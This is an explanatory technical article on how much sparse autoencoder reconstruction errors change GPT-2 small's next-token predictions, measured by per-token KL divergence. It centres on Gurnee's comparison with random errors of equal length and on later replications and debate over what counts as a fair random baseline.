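# Heavy-tailed per-token divergence in sparse autoencoder reconstructions

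## Replacing an activation and measuring the change in the prediction

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that interpretability researchers train on the internal states of a language model. It approximates each state, a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise. The approximation is never exact, and one way to measure how much the error matters is to run the language model on the SAE's version of the state and compare the new prediction with the original. The prediction barely changes at most places in a text, but it changes a great deal at some. In statistics, a distribution is "heavy-tailed" if its extreme values become rare more slowly than in any exponential distribution, though people often use the term more loosely for anything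 with a long run of large values.

### Tokens, predictions and activations

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities sum to one and are together called the next-token distribution. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that SAE researchers use heavily because it takes little compute to run, has a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens. After "The capital of France is", a competent model puts much of its probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest over thousands of other tokens.

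Models of this kind are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in the way most SAE work relies on. The model first turns each token into a vector. Each layer in turn reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. A last step converts the final vector into one score per vocabulary item, and the scores into probabilities. The residual stream at a position is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An activation vector is the value of the residual stream, or of some other internal quantity such as a single layer's output, at one layer and one position.

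Attention layers move information from earlier positions to later ones, so changing the residual stream at one token can alter the predictions at later tokens as well as at that token.

### The autoencoder

The SAE works on one activation vector at a time. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write the standard version in two lines. For an activation x, the encoder computes a much longer vector f, and the decoder turns f back into an approximation x̂:

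f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so many entries of f are zero. The columns of the decoder matrix W_dec are the dictionary directions, and each entry of f is the coefficient of one direction in the sum. The dictionary has far more directions than the activation has dimensions. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) used SAEs with 46,080 directions for the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 small.

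Training adjusts the matrices to minimise a loss with two terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of f)

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, x − x̂. The second is a penalty proportional to the total activity in f, scaled by λ, which pushes most entries to zero. The penalty also directly causes some of the reconstruction error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give a minimal example, an SAE with a single direction, a true value of 1 and λ = 1. Minimising (1 − f)² + f gives f = 1/2, so the SAE reconstructs half of the correct value, even though f = 1 would reconstruct it exactly. They call this bias shrinkage. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoid the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their encoder keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and they train on the squared error alone.

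The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of dictionary directions active per token. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025), a benchmark suite covering more than 200 SAEs, gives 20 to 200 as the typical range in the literature. A higher L0 generally reduces the error but makes the description harder to read.

Neither term of the training loss depends on the model's predictions. The squared-error term penalizes errors of the same length equally, whatever their direction, but later layers may respond strongly to an error in one direction and hardly at all to an error in another. To learn how a reconstruction affects the prediction, one has to substitute it for the original activation and measure the change. The natural comparison is with the change caused by random errors of the same length.

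Researchers call this replacement splicing. They run the model on a text up to the chosen layer, pass the activation there through the SAE, put x̂ in place of x, and run the remaining layers with their weights unchanged. They usually splice at every position at once. The prediction at a given token then reflects both that token's reconstruction error and errors at earlier tokens, which attention carries forward. Splicing at a single position separates the two effects.

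### The divergence at one token

Splicing leaves two next-token distributions at each position: P from the original model and Q from the spliced one. The per-token KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) reduces the difference between them to one number:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) · ln( P(v) / Q(v) )

with the sum running over every token v in the vocabulary. The natural logarithm makes the unit the nat, about 1.44 bits. The value is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere, never negative, and without an upper limit.

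The online explainer *six and a half intuitions for kl divergence* describes KL divergence as the average extra surprise for someone who expects Q when events follow P. The surprise at an event is minus the logarithm of the probability that person gave it. Here, P is the original model's next-token distribution and Q is the spliced model's, so KL divergence is the average extra surprise from using the spliced model's probabilities when the next token is drawn from the original's.

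KL is large only when the spliced model gives much less probability to tokens that the original model considered likely. Each logarithm is weighted by P(v), so tokens that the original considered unlikely contribute little. A token whose probability falls from one in a thousand to one in a billion adds 0.001 × ln(1,000,000), or about 0.014 nats. If the original is almost certain of a token and the spliced model gives that token a probability of 0.001, the KL is about ln(1000), or 6.9 nats. At 0.0001 it would be 9.2 nats. Because KL is a weighted average of the log-ratios, it cannot exceed the largest of them. A KL of 5 nats therefore requires at least one token whose probability has dropped by a factor of at least e⁵, about 148, and the tokens that dropped steeply must together have held a good share of the original's probability.

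Small shifts in the prediction, by contrast, produce very little divergence. If P is an even split between two tokens and Q is 55 to 45, the KL is 0.005 nats; at 60 to 40 it is 0.020. For nearby distributions, KL grows roughly with the square of the shift, so doubling the shift roughly quadruples the divergence. Some of the contrast between positions where the prediction barely changes and positions where it changes a lot therefore comes from the measure itself.

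The KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. Suppose the original model splits its probability evenly between two tokens, while the spliced model gives them 0.999 and 0.001. With the original first, the KL is 2.76 nats, because the spliced model gives almost no probability to a token that has probability one half under the original. With the spliced model first, it is 0.69 nats. As the second token's probability under the spliced model approaches zero, the first value grows without limit, while the second never exceeds ln 2. The two orders give nearly the same value for small shifts, so the choice matters most at the positions where splicing does the most damage. Putting the original first is the natural choice for measuring what splicing destroys.

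Papers differ in which distribution they put first in the KL divergence. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) writes the KL score in SAEBench with the original distribution first. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a training method for SAEs, writes a score of the same design with the SAE's distribution first. Braun and colleagues, who train SAEs on the divergence, also put the spliced output first in their notation, but *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes their loss as taking the original output as the reference. Some of this may be loose notation rather than a difference in what the code computes, but readers comparing KL figures across papers should still check which order was computed. Below, the original distribution always comes first.

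### Loss increase and loss recovered

Most SAE papers lead with a different measure, the increase in cross-entropy loss after splicing. A language model's cross-entropy loss at a position is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. For a true next token t, the increase is ln(P(t)/Q(t)), and papers normally report the average over a test set. One of the SAEs that Braun and colleagues trained in the ordinary way, at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, has an L0 of 69.4 and raises the average loss by 0.145 nats from a baseline of 3.139. This means that the geometric mean of the correct token's probability falls by about 13 per cent.

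A loss increase of 0.145 is hard to judge on its own, so many authors rescale it. Loss recovered, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues define it, is

1 − (spliced loss − original loss) / (zero-ablated loss − original loss)

where zero-ablation means replacing the activation with a vector of zeros. An SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0 per cent and a perfect one 100. Karvonen and colleagues use this as their main measure of reconstruction, computed on 3,200 sequences of 128 tokens, with KL as an additional metric. Loss-based scoring is still current: *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) evaluates its SAEs in GPT-2 small by the rise in cross-entropy.

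Almost any reconstruction scores well after rescaling, because the denominator is the increase in loss from setting the whole residual stream to zero, which wrecks the model. If the original loss is 3 nats, the zero-ablated loss 13 and the spliced loss 3.5, the SAE recovers 95 per cent of the loss, even though the typical probability of the correct token has fallen by nearly two fifths. Gao and colleagues report that their largest SAE, with 16 million dictionary directions, scores 98.2 per cent when spliced into GPT-4, but the resulting loss is what one would expect from a language model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The KL scores in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* and *C²R* are inflated in the same way, because they divide by the divergence under zero-ablation.

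A second limitation of the loss increase is that, at each position, it uses only the probability of the token that comes next in the text. No choice of denominator fixes this. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and the prediction is P = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) before splicing and Q = (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) after. The most likely token has changed from the first to the second, but the change in loss depends on which token comes next in the text.

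| True next token | Probability before | Probability after | Loss increase (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.1 | +2.08 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.8 | −2.08 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

If the third token comes next, the loss does not change, so a loss-based score for the reconstruction would be perfect. If the second comes next, the loss falls, and splicing appears to have improved the model. The KL is about 1.46 nats in every row because it does not depend on the true token.

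The table also shows how the two measures are related. Weighting each row's loss increase by its original probability and summing gives 0.8 × 2.08 − 0.1 × 2.08 + 0 = 1.46, which is the KL. Per-token KL is therefore the expected loss increase if the next token were drawn from the original model's distribution. The two measures should be close when averaged over many positions in text that the model predicts with well-calibrated probabilities. At a single position, the loss increase is a noisy, single-sample estimate of the KL, which is a good reason to prefer KL for finding the most affected positions.

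### Whether every difference needs explaining

Not everyone accepts that an SAE ought to preserve the whole output distribution. The objection predates the work on SAE errors and appears in the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, which proposes testing hypotheses about what a network computes by swapping its activations. The appendix defends comparing expected losses instead of full output distributions. If noise drives part of a model's behaviour, matching the full distribution requires explaining the noise, and even a randomly initialised network that does nothing interesting would need an explanation. A comment under a related essay, *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, argues that when interference inside the model shows up as random noise in its output, KL penalises an explanation for failing to reproduce that interference.

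By this argument, an SAE has very likely lost something valuable if the original model gives the correct token much more probability than the spliced model does. It is much less clear that anything valuable is lost when the two models differ only in how they rank wrong tokens, and an SAE that discards such differences might even be working as intended.

The main argument for KL over the loss is that the loss can miss changes in the model's confident mistakes. Suppose the original model puts 0.8 on a wrong token, and the spliced model puts 0.8 on a different wrong token while giving the correct token the same probability as before. The loss is unchanged, even though the error is different. Someone studying the model's errors needs an SAE that preserves them, and the loss doesn't measure this. KL also filters out much of the noise, because it gives very little weight to changes among tokens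 to which the original model gave low probability. A squared difference of log-probabilities would count those changes in full.

The objection seems strongest where the divergence is small. A few hundredths of a nat could well be interference that nobody needs to explain, although we need a baseline, not just KL, to tell where such noise ends. A position at 5 nats is much harder to dismiss this way. The spliced model gives very little probability there to what the original model predicted, so one would have to argue that the original's own prediction was arbitrary.

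## Whether SAE errors do more damage than random errors of the same size

When splicing in an SAE reconstruction gives a KL of 0.1 nats, the SAE may have lost something the model needed, or any error of that length may produce about 0.1 nats at that layer. To tell these cases apart, Wes Gurnee (2024) compared SAE errors with random errors of the same length in GPT-2 small (*SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, AI Alignment Forum). On average, the SAE reconstructions changed the model's predictions at least twice as much as random points equally far from the original activation.

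### The experiment

Gurnee worried that the SAE training loss is only a proxy for what researchers want, which is a decomposition into the variables the model computes with. If the proxy were good, replacing an activation with a close reconstruction should change the model's prediction little, and certainly no more than replacing it with a random point at the same distance would.

Gurnee used SAEs that Joseph Bloom had trained and released for the residual stream at every layer of GPT-2 small. Each SAE has about 24,600 dictionary directions, 32 for every dimension of the activation. Gurnee ran 2 million tokens of text through the model, in 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens, and replaced the activations at one layer at a time, in most runs at every position.

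The main comparison uses the ε-random substitution, which replaces the 768-dimensional activation x with a point at distance ε from it in a uniformly random direction. Here ε is the length of the SAE's reconstruction error at the same position, so a token that the SAE reconstructs badly also receives a large random error. A standard way to draw the random point is to take 768 independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero, rescale the list to length ε and add it to x.

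Gurnee added four more substitutions. Two match the cosine similarity between x and its reconstruction (the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way). The other two change only the vector's norm (its length).

| Substitution | What replaces x | What it shares with the SAE reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| ε-random | A random point at distance ε from x | Error length |
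| θ-random, original norm | A random vector at the same angle to x, as long as x | Cosine similarity |
| θ-random, SAE norm | A random vector at the same angle to x, as long as the reconstruction | Cosine similarity, norm and error length |
| SAE-norm | x itself, rescaled to the reconstruction's length | Norm |
| Norm-corrected SAE | The reconstruction, rescaled to the length of x | Direction |

The θ-random vector with the SAE reconstruction's norm also has the same error length, because a vector's length and its angle to x determine its distance from x. It lies on the same sphere around x as the ε-random point, but only on the part where vectors have the same length as the reconstruction.

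### The average damage

For the residual-stream SAEs, substituting the reconstruction gave a mean KL 2.2 to 4.5 times as high as the ε-random substitution did, depending on the layer, and increased cross-entropy loss two to four times as much. Gurnee interpreted his histograms as showing that the whole distribution had shifted, not just a few outliers.

If KL grows with the square of the error's length, as it does for small changes in the prediction, these ratios mean that a random error would have to be about 1.5 to 2.1 times as long as the SAE error to do the same damage. This conversion is rough because the square law fails once the errors are large.

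All three random substitutions gave about the same KL, well above zero but far below the SAE's. Gurnee explains that they agree because a random direction in high-dimensional space is almost always nearly perpendicular to any given vector. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between the two is typically within a few hundredths of zero. A random error therefore mostly changes the direction of x rather than its length. When the error is short compared with x, choosing a random substitute at a fixed distance from x is nearly equivalent to choosing one at a fixed angle to x.

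The norm-corrected reconstruction did slightly more damage than the plain one. Rescaling a reconstruction to the original's length can move it farther from the original. Suppose x has length 1 and the reconstruction has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to it. The closest point to x in the reconstruction's direction has length 0.95 and is 0.312 away from x. Stretching it to length 1 increases the distance to 0.316.

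### Shrinkage

Gurnee used the rescaled substitutions to test whether the sparsity penalty causes the gap by making reconstructions too short. Shortening x to the reconstruction's length produced almost no KL divergence. Gurnee concluded that the damage comes from the reconstruction's direction rather than shrinkage.

Length should matter so little here because GPT-2 normalises the residual stream before each attention and feed-forward layer, so those layers receive nearly the same input when the whole vector shrinks. *Size Doesn't Matter*, which proposes an SAE encoder that depends less on the length of its input, also notes that normalisation discards magnitude. Shrinking the vector still has a small effect because later layers add their outputs at full size, which gives the shortened activation slightly less weight in the sum.

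Even so, the control rules out less than Gurnee's conclusion suggests. It scales every component of the vector by the same factor, while the sparsity penalty shrinks smaller coefficients proportionally more. Suppose two perpendicular dictionary directions have true coefficients of 4 and 1. With the penalty strength set to 1, as in Rajamanoharan and colleagues' minimal example of shrinkage, the penalty reduces each coefficient by 0.5, leaving 3.5 and 0.5. That removes an eighth of the larger coefficient and half of the smaller. Stretching the result back to its original length gives about 4.08 and 0.58, so the second coefficient is still far below its true value of 1. The control shows that lost length alone is harmless, but unequal shrinkage also changes the direction of the reconstruction, which could still contribute to the gap.

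Later SAE designs reduce shrinkage but don't eliminate it. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that reconstructions from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, were still about 10 per cent shorter than the activations.

### Errors at several positions

When spliced in at every position, an SAE may also do more damage than random noise because it makes similar errors at many tokens in a sequence, while the random errors at different tokens are independent. Independent errors partly cancel when attention mixes them. If an attention layer averaged 16 positions equally, independent errors of the same length would shrink to about a quarter of that length, whereas identical errors wouldn't shrink. The SAE could then look worse than random noise over a whole sequence even if each of its errors alone did no more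 harm than a random one.

To test this, Gurnee intervened on token 32 alone, in 16,000 sequences, and measured the KL at that token and the ones after it. Every substitution did less damage than when applied throughout the sequence, but the gap between SAE and random errors remained. At token 32, the SAE's KL was more than twice the random one at every layer, and the same was true at token 33 except at layer 11. Layer 11 is the last in GPT-2 small, so an error there can barely affect the next token through attention, which may explain the exception.

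Compounding could still add to the gap in the full-sequence runs, but it can't be the main cause, since a twofold difference remains when there is only one initial error.

### Attention outputs and Riggs's replication

Gurnee repeated the basic test on a different family of SAEs, trained by other researchers on the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention heads. The ratio was much smaller, between 0.9 and 1.7 depending on the layer. A ratio of 0.9 means the reconstruction did slightly less damage than random noise. The change in norm also accounted for more of the difference. That fits the architecture, because GPT-2 adds an attention layer's output to the residual stream without normalising it first, so a shortened output has less influence on the sum.

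Gurnee had expected a smaller gap here. Replacing one layer's output is a much milder intervention than replacing the residual stream, which contains the outputs of all the layers before it. This explains why the KL should be lower, but less clearly why the ratio should be. The random error is equally mild, and if both KLs shrank by the same factor, the ratio would not change. The errors of the attention SAEs probably also point in less harmful directions, relative to random errors, than those of the residual-stream SAEs.

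Logan Riggs reported a partial replication in a comment under Gurnee's post, testing the attention and feed-forward outputs of layers 0 and 1 in GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M. His results differed from Gurnee's at the attention output of GPT-2's layer 0, where random perturbations had a very large effect. The highest KL from a random perturbation that he mentions, evidently at that layer, was about 2.6 nats, while the KL from his SAE was 0.46 nats, less than a fifth as large.

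Riggs thought that both sets of results were probably correct. He had matched random vectors by cosine similarity instead of distance, and his SAE's cosine similarity at that layer was low. The two kinds of matching are nearly equivalent for good reconstructions but differ for poor ones. For a reconstruction 0.9 times as long as the original, the table compares its angle to the original, which a cosine-matched random vector shares, with the typical angle of a random point that matches only its distance.

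| Cosine similarity of the reconstruction | Distance from the original (original length = 1) | Angle with cosine matched | Typical angle with only distance matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 18° | 18° |
| 0.3 | 1.13 | 73° | 48° |

In the second row, the distance-matched vector turns much less than the SAE reconstruction because most random errors of that size also make the vector longer. A cosine-matched vector turns as far as the reconstruction does, so it is a harsher perturbation and makes the SAE look better by comparison.

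Riggs's SAE also did more damage at that layer than the one Gurnee had tested, so it was probably a poorer reconstruction. Riggs found that GPT-2's layer 0 attention output was unusually fragile, with the loss rising steeply after even small changes in direction. He suggested that SAE errors might do less damage than random noise when cosine similarity is low and more damage when it is high, which is the range that matters more for a usable SAE. His replication didn't cover the residual stream, where Gurnee had found the large gap, so it doesn't overturn the main result. It does give a reason not to quote one ratio for all SAEs and all parts of a model.

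### A replication on the residual stream

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) is the closest to a full replication. It also used GPT-2 small, with 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens, and tested Bloom's SAEs and the conventionally trained SAEs of Braun and colleagues, at several levels of sparsity. The reconstructions again changed the predictions significantly more than random points at the same distance, but Lee and Heimersheim consider that comparison unfair because real activations don't vary equally in all directions.

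In an update to *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom reported a bug in the code for "ghost gradients", a technique meant to revive dictionary directions that have stopped activating. He investigated and judged that the SAEs were still quite good. Lee and Heimersheim also found the gap in another group's SAEs, so the bug is unlikely to have caused it.

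### What might cause the gap

Gurnee concluded that SAE errors are systematic, and the single-token test supports this well. He also concluded, more tentatively, that reducing reconstruction error further might not make SAEs more faithful to the model.

There is fairly good evidence against the strong form of that second conclusion. Gao and colleagues varied the size of their SAEs while holding L0 fixed, and found that KL and squared error followed a clean power law. In their setting, smaller errors went with smaller divergence. But if the KL from SAE errors and the KL from random errors fell in proportion, an SAE could improve steadily and still be three times as damaging as random noise of the same size.

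Lee and Heimersheim note that the SAEs Braun and colleagues trained on the divergence itself tend to have long reconstruction errors but low KL. Those errors must lie mostly in directions that have little effect on the later layers. Error length is therefore a reasonable guide to progress within one training method, but a poor way to compare SAEs trained for different objectives.

Gurnee didn't know why the gap existed, but he listed several possibilities. The random baseline might be flawed. He also suspected what he called dense features, properties of the text that are present at nearly every token or that tend to occur together. A sparsity penalty discourages an SAE from representing all of them. For example, GPT-2 small's position embeddings, the vectors that encode where a token stands in the sequence, span about 20 dimensions, so an SAE might need about 20 active directions for position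 alone. An SAE at the sparse end of the usual range would then have none left for anything else. Similarly, a mention of Central Park might require separate directions for the park, New York City, New York State and the United States at the same time.

An SAE under this pressure would omit some features entirely. Random noise instead disturbs every feature slightly, and Gurnee suggested that this changes the model's prediction less. The idea is plausible, since a model that tolerates small disturbances to every feature could still fail when one it needs is missing, but his experiment doesn't test it.

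He also thought that some features might be nonlinear, so that no sum of fixed directions could reproduce them. Engels and colleagues later fitted a linear map that predicts the SAE's error from the original activation, and split the error into the part the map predicts and the remainder, which they call nonlinear error. They added each part back to the reconstruction at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Each part accounted for the loss increase roughly in proportion to its size, and if either did more than its share, it was the linear part. If nonlinear features caused the extra damage, one would expect the nonlinear part to be more harmful. However, the experiment didn't include random errors of equal length, so it can't show whether the errors of Gemma's SAEs do more damage than random ones.

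Insufficient training was also on Gurnee's list. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from February 2026, found that training SAEs on ten times as much data made splicing much less harmful in Pythia models. For SAEs with 32 active directions per token at a middle layer, the relative increase in loss fell from 27 to 10 per cent in Pythia-70M and from 29 to 8 per cent in Pythia-410M. The log doesn't compare these results with random errors, so the improvement might come from smaller errors, less harmful error directions or both.

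A test of this kind should match the length of the error, not the share of variance that the SAE explains. In the same log, with only 8 active directions, the SAE explained 96 per cent of the variance for the larger model and 81 per cent for the smaller one, yet splicing raised the loss by 76 per cent in the larger model and 66 per cent in the smaller. The uncertainty ranges for the loss overlap, but the larger model's activations varied so much more that even a long error could be a small part of the total variance. Relative to the activation's length, the error was longer in the larger model.

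Bloom used the same dictionary size and aimed for about the same L0 at every layer, although some layers may need more active directions than others. Gurnee took the variation in the gap from layer to layer as a hint of this.

A strong response to SAE errors may also not count against SAEs. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jack Lindsey removed or doubled the contribution of single dictionary directions in a four-layer transformer and compared the increase in loss with that from other perturbations of the same size. The model responded more strongly to the dictionary directions than chance would predict, which he took as preliminary evidence that SAEs find directions the model uses. If an SAE found the right directions but got their coefficients slightly wrong, all its errors would lie along those sensitive directions and could therefore do more damage than random noise of the same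 size. Gurnee's ratio can't distinguish these coefficient errors from the loss of important features, which would matter much more to someone using the SAE.

### Newer models

Gurnee's last hypothesis was that the gap is a quirk of GPT-2. Both families of SAEs in his post were trained on that model, and he asked readers to repeat the test on their own. Nobody appears to have published the same test on a newer or larger model. The evidence for a large gap in the residual stream therefore rests on SAEs from 2024 trained on GPT-2 small, a model from 2019.

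Researchers have spliced SAEs into newer models many times, but without comparing the SAE errors to random errors of the same size. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports how much splicing increased the loss in nine models. The increase was 0.081 nats in GPT-2, 0.080 in Gemma-2-9B, 0.089 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.238 in Pythia-6.9B, the highest of the nine. Splicing therefore still increases the loss in models dozens of times the size of GPT-2 small, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the increase random errors of the same size would have caused.

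The same paper also suggests that the direction of the error matters in newer models, to very different degrees. It tests a variant that restores the activation's first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most, alongside the SAE's reconstruction. Restoring it cut the loss increase in Qwen-2.5-7B by 44 per cent, from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. In the other eight models, the reduction was between 0.6 and 10.6 per cent. A ratio measured in GPT-2 small therefore might not predict the ratio in Qwen well, or in any other model whose activations are distributed very differently.

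*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses random baselines on newer models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, but it randomises the SAE itself. Its baselines fix the dictionary directions or their activation patterns at random values, to test whether training produces a better dictionary than chance. An SAE could beat these baselines easily and still make errors more damaging than random ones. A control with random errors of the same size would be easy to add. Anyone who splices an SAE into a model already has the length of the error at every position, so the comparison needs only a random direction at each position and one more run of the layers above the SAE.

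## What counts as a fair random error

Lee and Heimersheim object that Gurnee's random errors are equally likely to point in any direction, unlike real activations, and so disrupt the model too little to be a fair comparison. When they drew random errors that match the spread of real activations, the SAE's average KL no longer looked unusually high. This affects how to interpret Gurnee's ratios, but it doesn't reduce the damage the SAE does.

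### The objection

The objection assumes that activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and that later layers respond only weakly to changes in directions where activations hardly vary. If both are true, most of the length of a uniformly random error lies in directions that barely affect the prediction. This is not true of an SAE's error, because the SAE trains on real activations and has little to get wrong in directions where they hardly vary. Its errors would then do more damage than random ones of the same length, even if the SAE had no special fault.

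Gurnee had raised this possibility with a hypothetical example in which activations have 1,000 dimensions but occupy only 500 of them, and the model mostly ignores the rest. A uniformly random error puts about half of its squared length into the ignored dimensions. If KL is proportional to the squared length that remains, an equally long error that stays within the other 500 dimensions raises KL twice as much, a ratio of 2. By the same arithmetic, ratios of 2.2 to 4.5 would mean that GPT-2 small uses between about 350 and 170 of its 768 dimensions. Those numbers aren't absurd, though no real model divides its dimensions so cleanly.

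A slightly more general version shows what the objection needs. Take the principal components of the activations as axes, and let h_i be the model's sensitivity to a small error along axis i. For small errors, the average KL is then roughly

ε² · Σ h_i s_i

where ε is the error's length and s_i is the average share of its squared length that lies along axis i. A uniformly random error has the same share, 1/768, on every axis. A covariance-matched perturbation, whose direction follows the spread of real activations, gives each axis roughly its share of the activations' variance. It does more damage than the uniform error only if the model is more sensitive, on the whole, along the axes where activations vary more.

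That isn't guaranteed, because an important signal could lie in a direction in which activations seldom vary. But there is good evidence that a perturbation's direction matters a great deal. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) found that the length of a random perturbation correlated only weakly with the resulting change in loss, and that the effect varied by up to three orders of magnitude depending on direction. More specifically, Lee and Heimersheim found that covariance-matched perturbations changed GPT-2 small's output more than uniformly random ones did.

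### A baseline that erased the original activation

An earlier attempt at a realistic baseline had a flaw. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) perturbed GPT-2 small's residual stream near the start of the model, at the last token of 10-token texts. They moved the original activation either towards real activations from unrelated texts or towards random ones drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The model's prediction changed sooner when the activation moved towards a real one than towards a random one, which they took as a sign that the model is especially sensitive to the features that real activations contain.

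The difficulty is in the phrase "moved towards". Lee and Heimersheim write every perturbation as x + αd, where x is the original activation, d is a unit vector and α is the length of the error. They compare five ways of choosing d. In the table, r stands for a random activation with realistic mean and covariance, and a stands for a real activation from elsewhere in the data.

| Perturbation | Direction d, before rescaling to length 1 | Subtracts the original activation |
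|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | Uniformly random | No |
| Cov-random difference | r − x | Yes |
| Real difference | a − x | Yes |
| Cov-random mixture | r₁ − r₂ | No |
| Real mixture | a₁ − a₂ | No |

Heimersheim and Mendel used the two difference directions. A step that covers half the distance from x to r keeps half of x and adds half of r. If x and r lie equally far from the average activation, in unrelated directions, then removing x's deviation from that average accounts for half of the squared length of r − x. A step along a mixture direction keeps all of x and adds the difference between two unrelated activations.

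Both difference directions changed the output more than the corresponding mixture directions did, and the gap between real and random activations almost disappeared once Lee and Heimersheim switched to mixtures. They concluded that the subtraction had probably influenced the earlier finding. Heimersheim, an author of both works, added a note to the earlier report saying that he had become less confident in that result. But the real and cov-random differences both subtract x, so the subtraction alone can't explain why one changed the output more than the other. Perhaps erasing the original activation has the most effect when a coherent one replaces it.

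Lee and Heimersheim prefer mixtures as a baseline because SAE errors "do not necessarily involve the original activation". This is only partly right, because when an SAE omits a feature present in x, its error subtracts that feature, and shrinkage subtracts a little of every feature the SAE does represent. Lee and Heimersheim themselves cite Lindsey's experiment, in which removing a dictionary direction's contribution had a much larger effect than doubling it, although both changes have the same length. If removing what is present generally does more harm than adding to it, a mixture is still a somewhat gentle baseline for an SAE that mostly omits features.

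### Gurnee's test with realistic errors

Lee and Heimersheim reran Gurnee's test and confirmed the gap between SAE errors and isotropic ones. They also tried both mixtures at the same error length, and these generally gave an average KL closer to the SAE's than isotropic errors did. At layer 6, SAEs with a range of L0 values had nearly the same average KL as the cov-random mixture.

They also scaled the errors at layer 6 up and down to see how the damage grows with length. For conventionally trained SAEs, average KL stayed close to that of the cov-random mixture over a wide range of lengths, so the agreement at the SAE's own error length is unlikely to be a coincidence. But at equal length, errors from sparser SAEs did more damage than errors from less sparse ones, so no single random baseline can match them all.

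Lee and Heimersheim write in the abstract of their 2024 NeurIPS workshop paper that SAE errors are "no longer pathologically high" against the improved baseline. They are more careful in the body, where they report considerable variation between layers. In the forum version, they suggest that the cause could be the baseline, the SAEs, or something peculiar to certain layers. The objection to Gurnee's baseline looks largely correct for layer 6. Across GPT-2 small as a whole, it seems to explain a good part of the gap, but how much varies by layer, and nobody has explained why.

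The baseline might fit some layers better than others partly because it matches the spread of the activations, not the spread of the SAE's errors. Training on squared error pushes an SAE to get the highest-variance directions right first, so its errors should be spread more evenly than the activations are. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* gives formulas that help show how much the two can differ. It splits the SAE's error into a part along the first principal component, which holds a share w₁ of the activations' variance, and a part perpendicular to it. If an SAE reconstructs the first component almost perfectly, its relative error on everything else is about 1/(1 − w₁) times its overall relative error. With w₁ at 0.9, an SAE that misses 2 per cent of the total variance misses 20 per cent of the variance outside that component.

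A covariance-matched error in such a model would lie mostly along the dominant direction, where the SAE makes almost no errors. It would damage predictions too much to be a fair baseline if they depend heavily on that direction, and too little if they hardly depend on it. A closer match would be the SAE's own error at an unrelated token, rescaled to the right length. That would preserve the typical directions of SAE errors while breaking the link between an error and the activation it belongs to. If these borrowed errors did as much damage as the real ones, the harm would come from the directions in which SAEs usually err. If they did less, it would come from what the SAE lost at the original token. Lee and Heimersheim's comparison doesn't include this control.

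Their comparison also uses KL averaged over all tokens. They assumed that functionally important directions cause a larger change on average, but acknowledged as a limitation that the mean might oversimplify. In some individual curves they examined, both mixtures generally changed the output more than isotropic noise, but the pattern was less clear than in the averages. Two substitutions can have the same average KL even if one has a small effect on many tokens and the other has a large effect on one token in a hundred. Agreement between the SAE and the mixture at layer 6 therefore doesn't show that realistic random errors produce equally extreme values, or that they produce them at the same tokens.

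If an SAE's errors did about as much harm as random errors of the same length in realistic directions, this would show only that the SAE is not unusually bad. Researchers train SAEs to keep what the model uses and discard the rest, so an SAE that did this well would make errors much less harmful than realistic noise.

### Scattered noise and changes along features

Under a rival explanation, SAE errors should also do more damage than isotropic ones, but this would be evidence in the SAEs' favour. The explanation starts from superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions. An active feature then produces a faint false signal along the directions of many others. To compute with these features, the model needs to suppress the faint signals while still responding to real ones, for instance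 by treating any signal below a threshold as zero.

A commenter under Gurnee's post applied this to his result. A small random error is nearly perpendicular to every direction that later layers read, so each reading changes only slightly and the model's error correction can absorb the changes. An error of the same length that lies along a few features changes a few readings a lot, and the error correction doesn't absorb these changes. Small coefficient errors in a good dictionary would produce this second kind of error, so a high KL would not be surprising.

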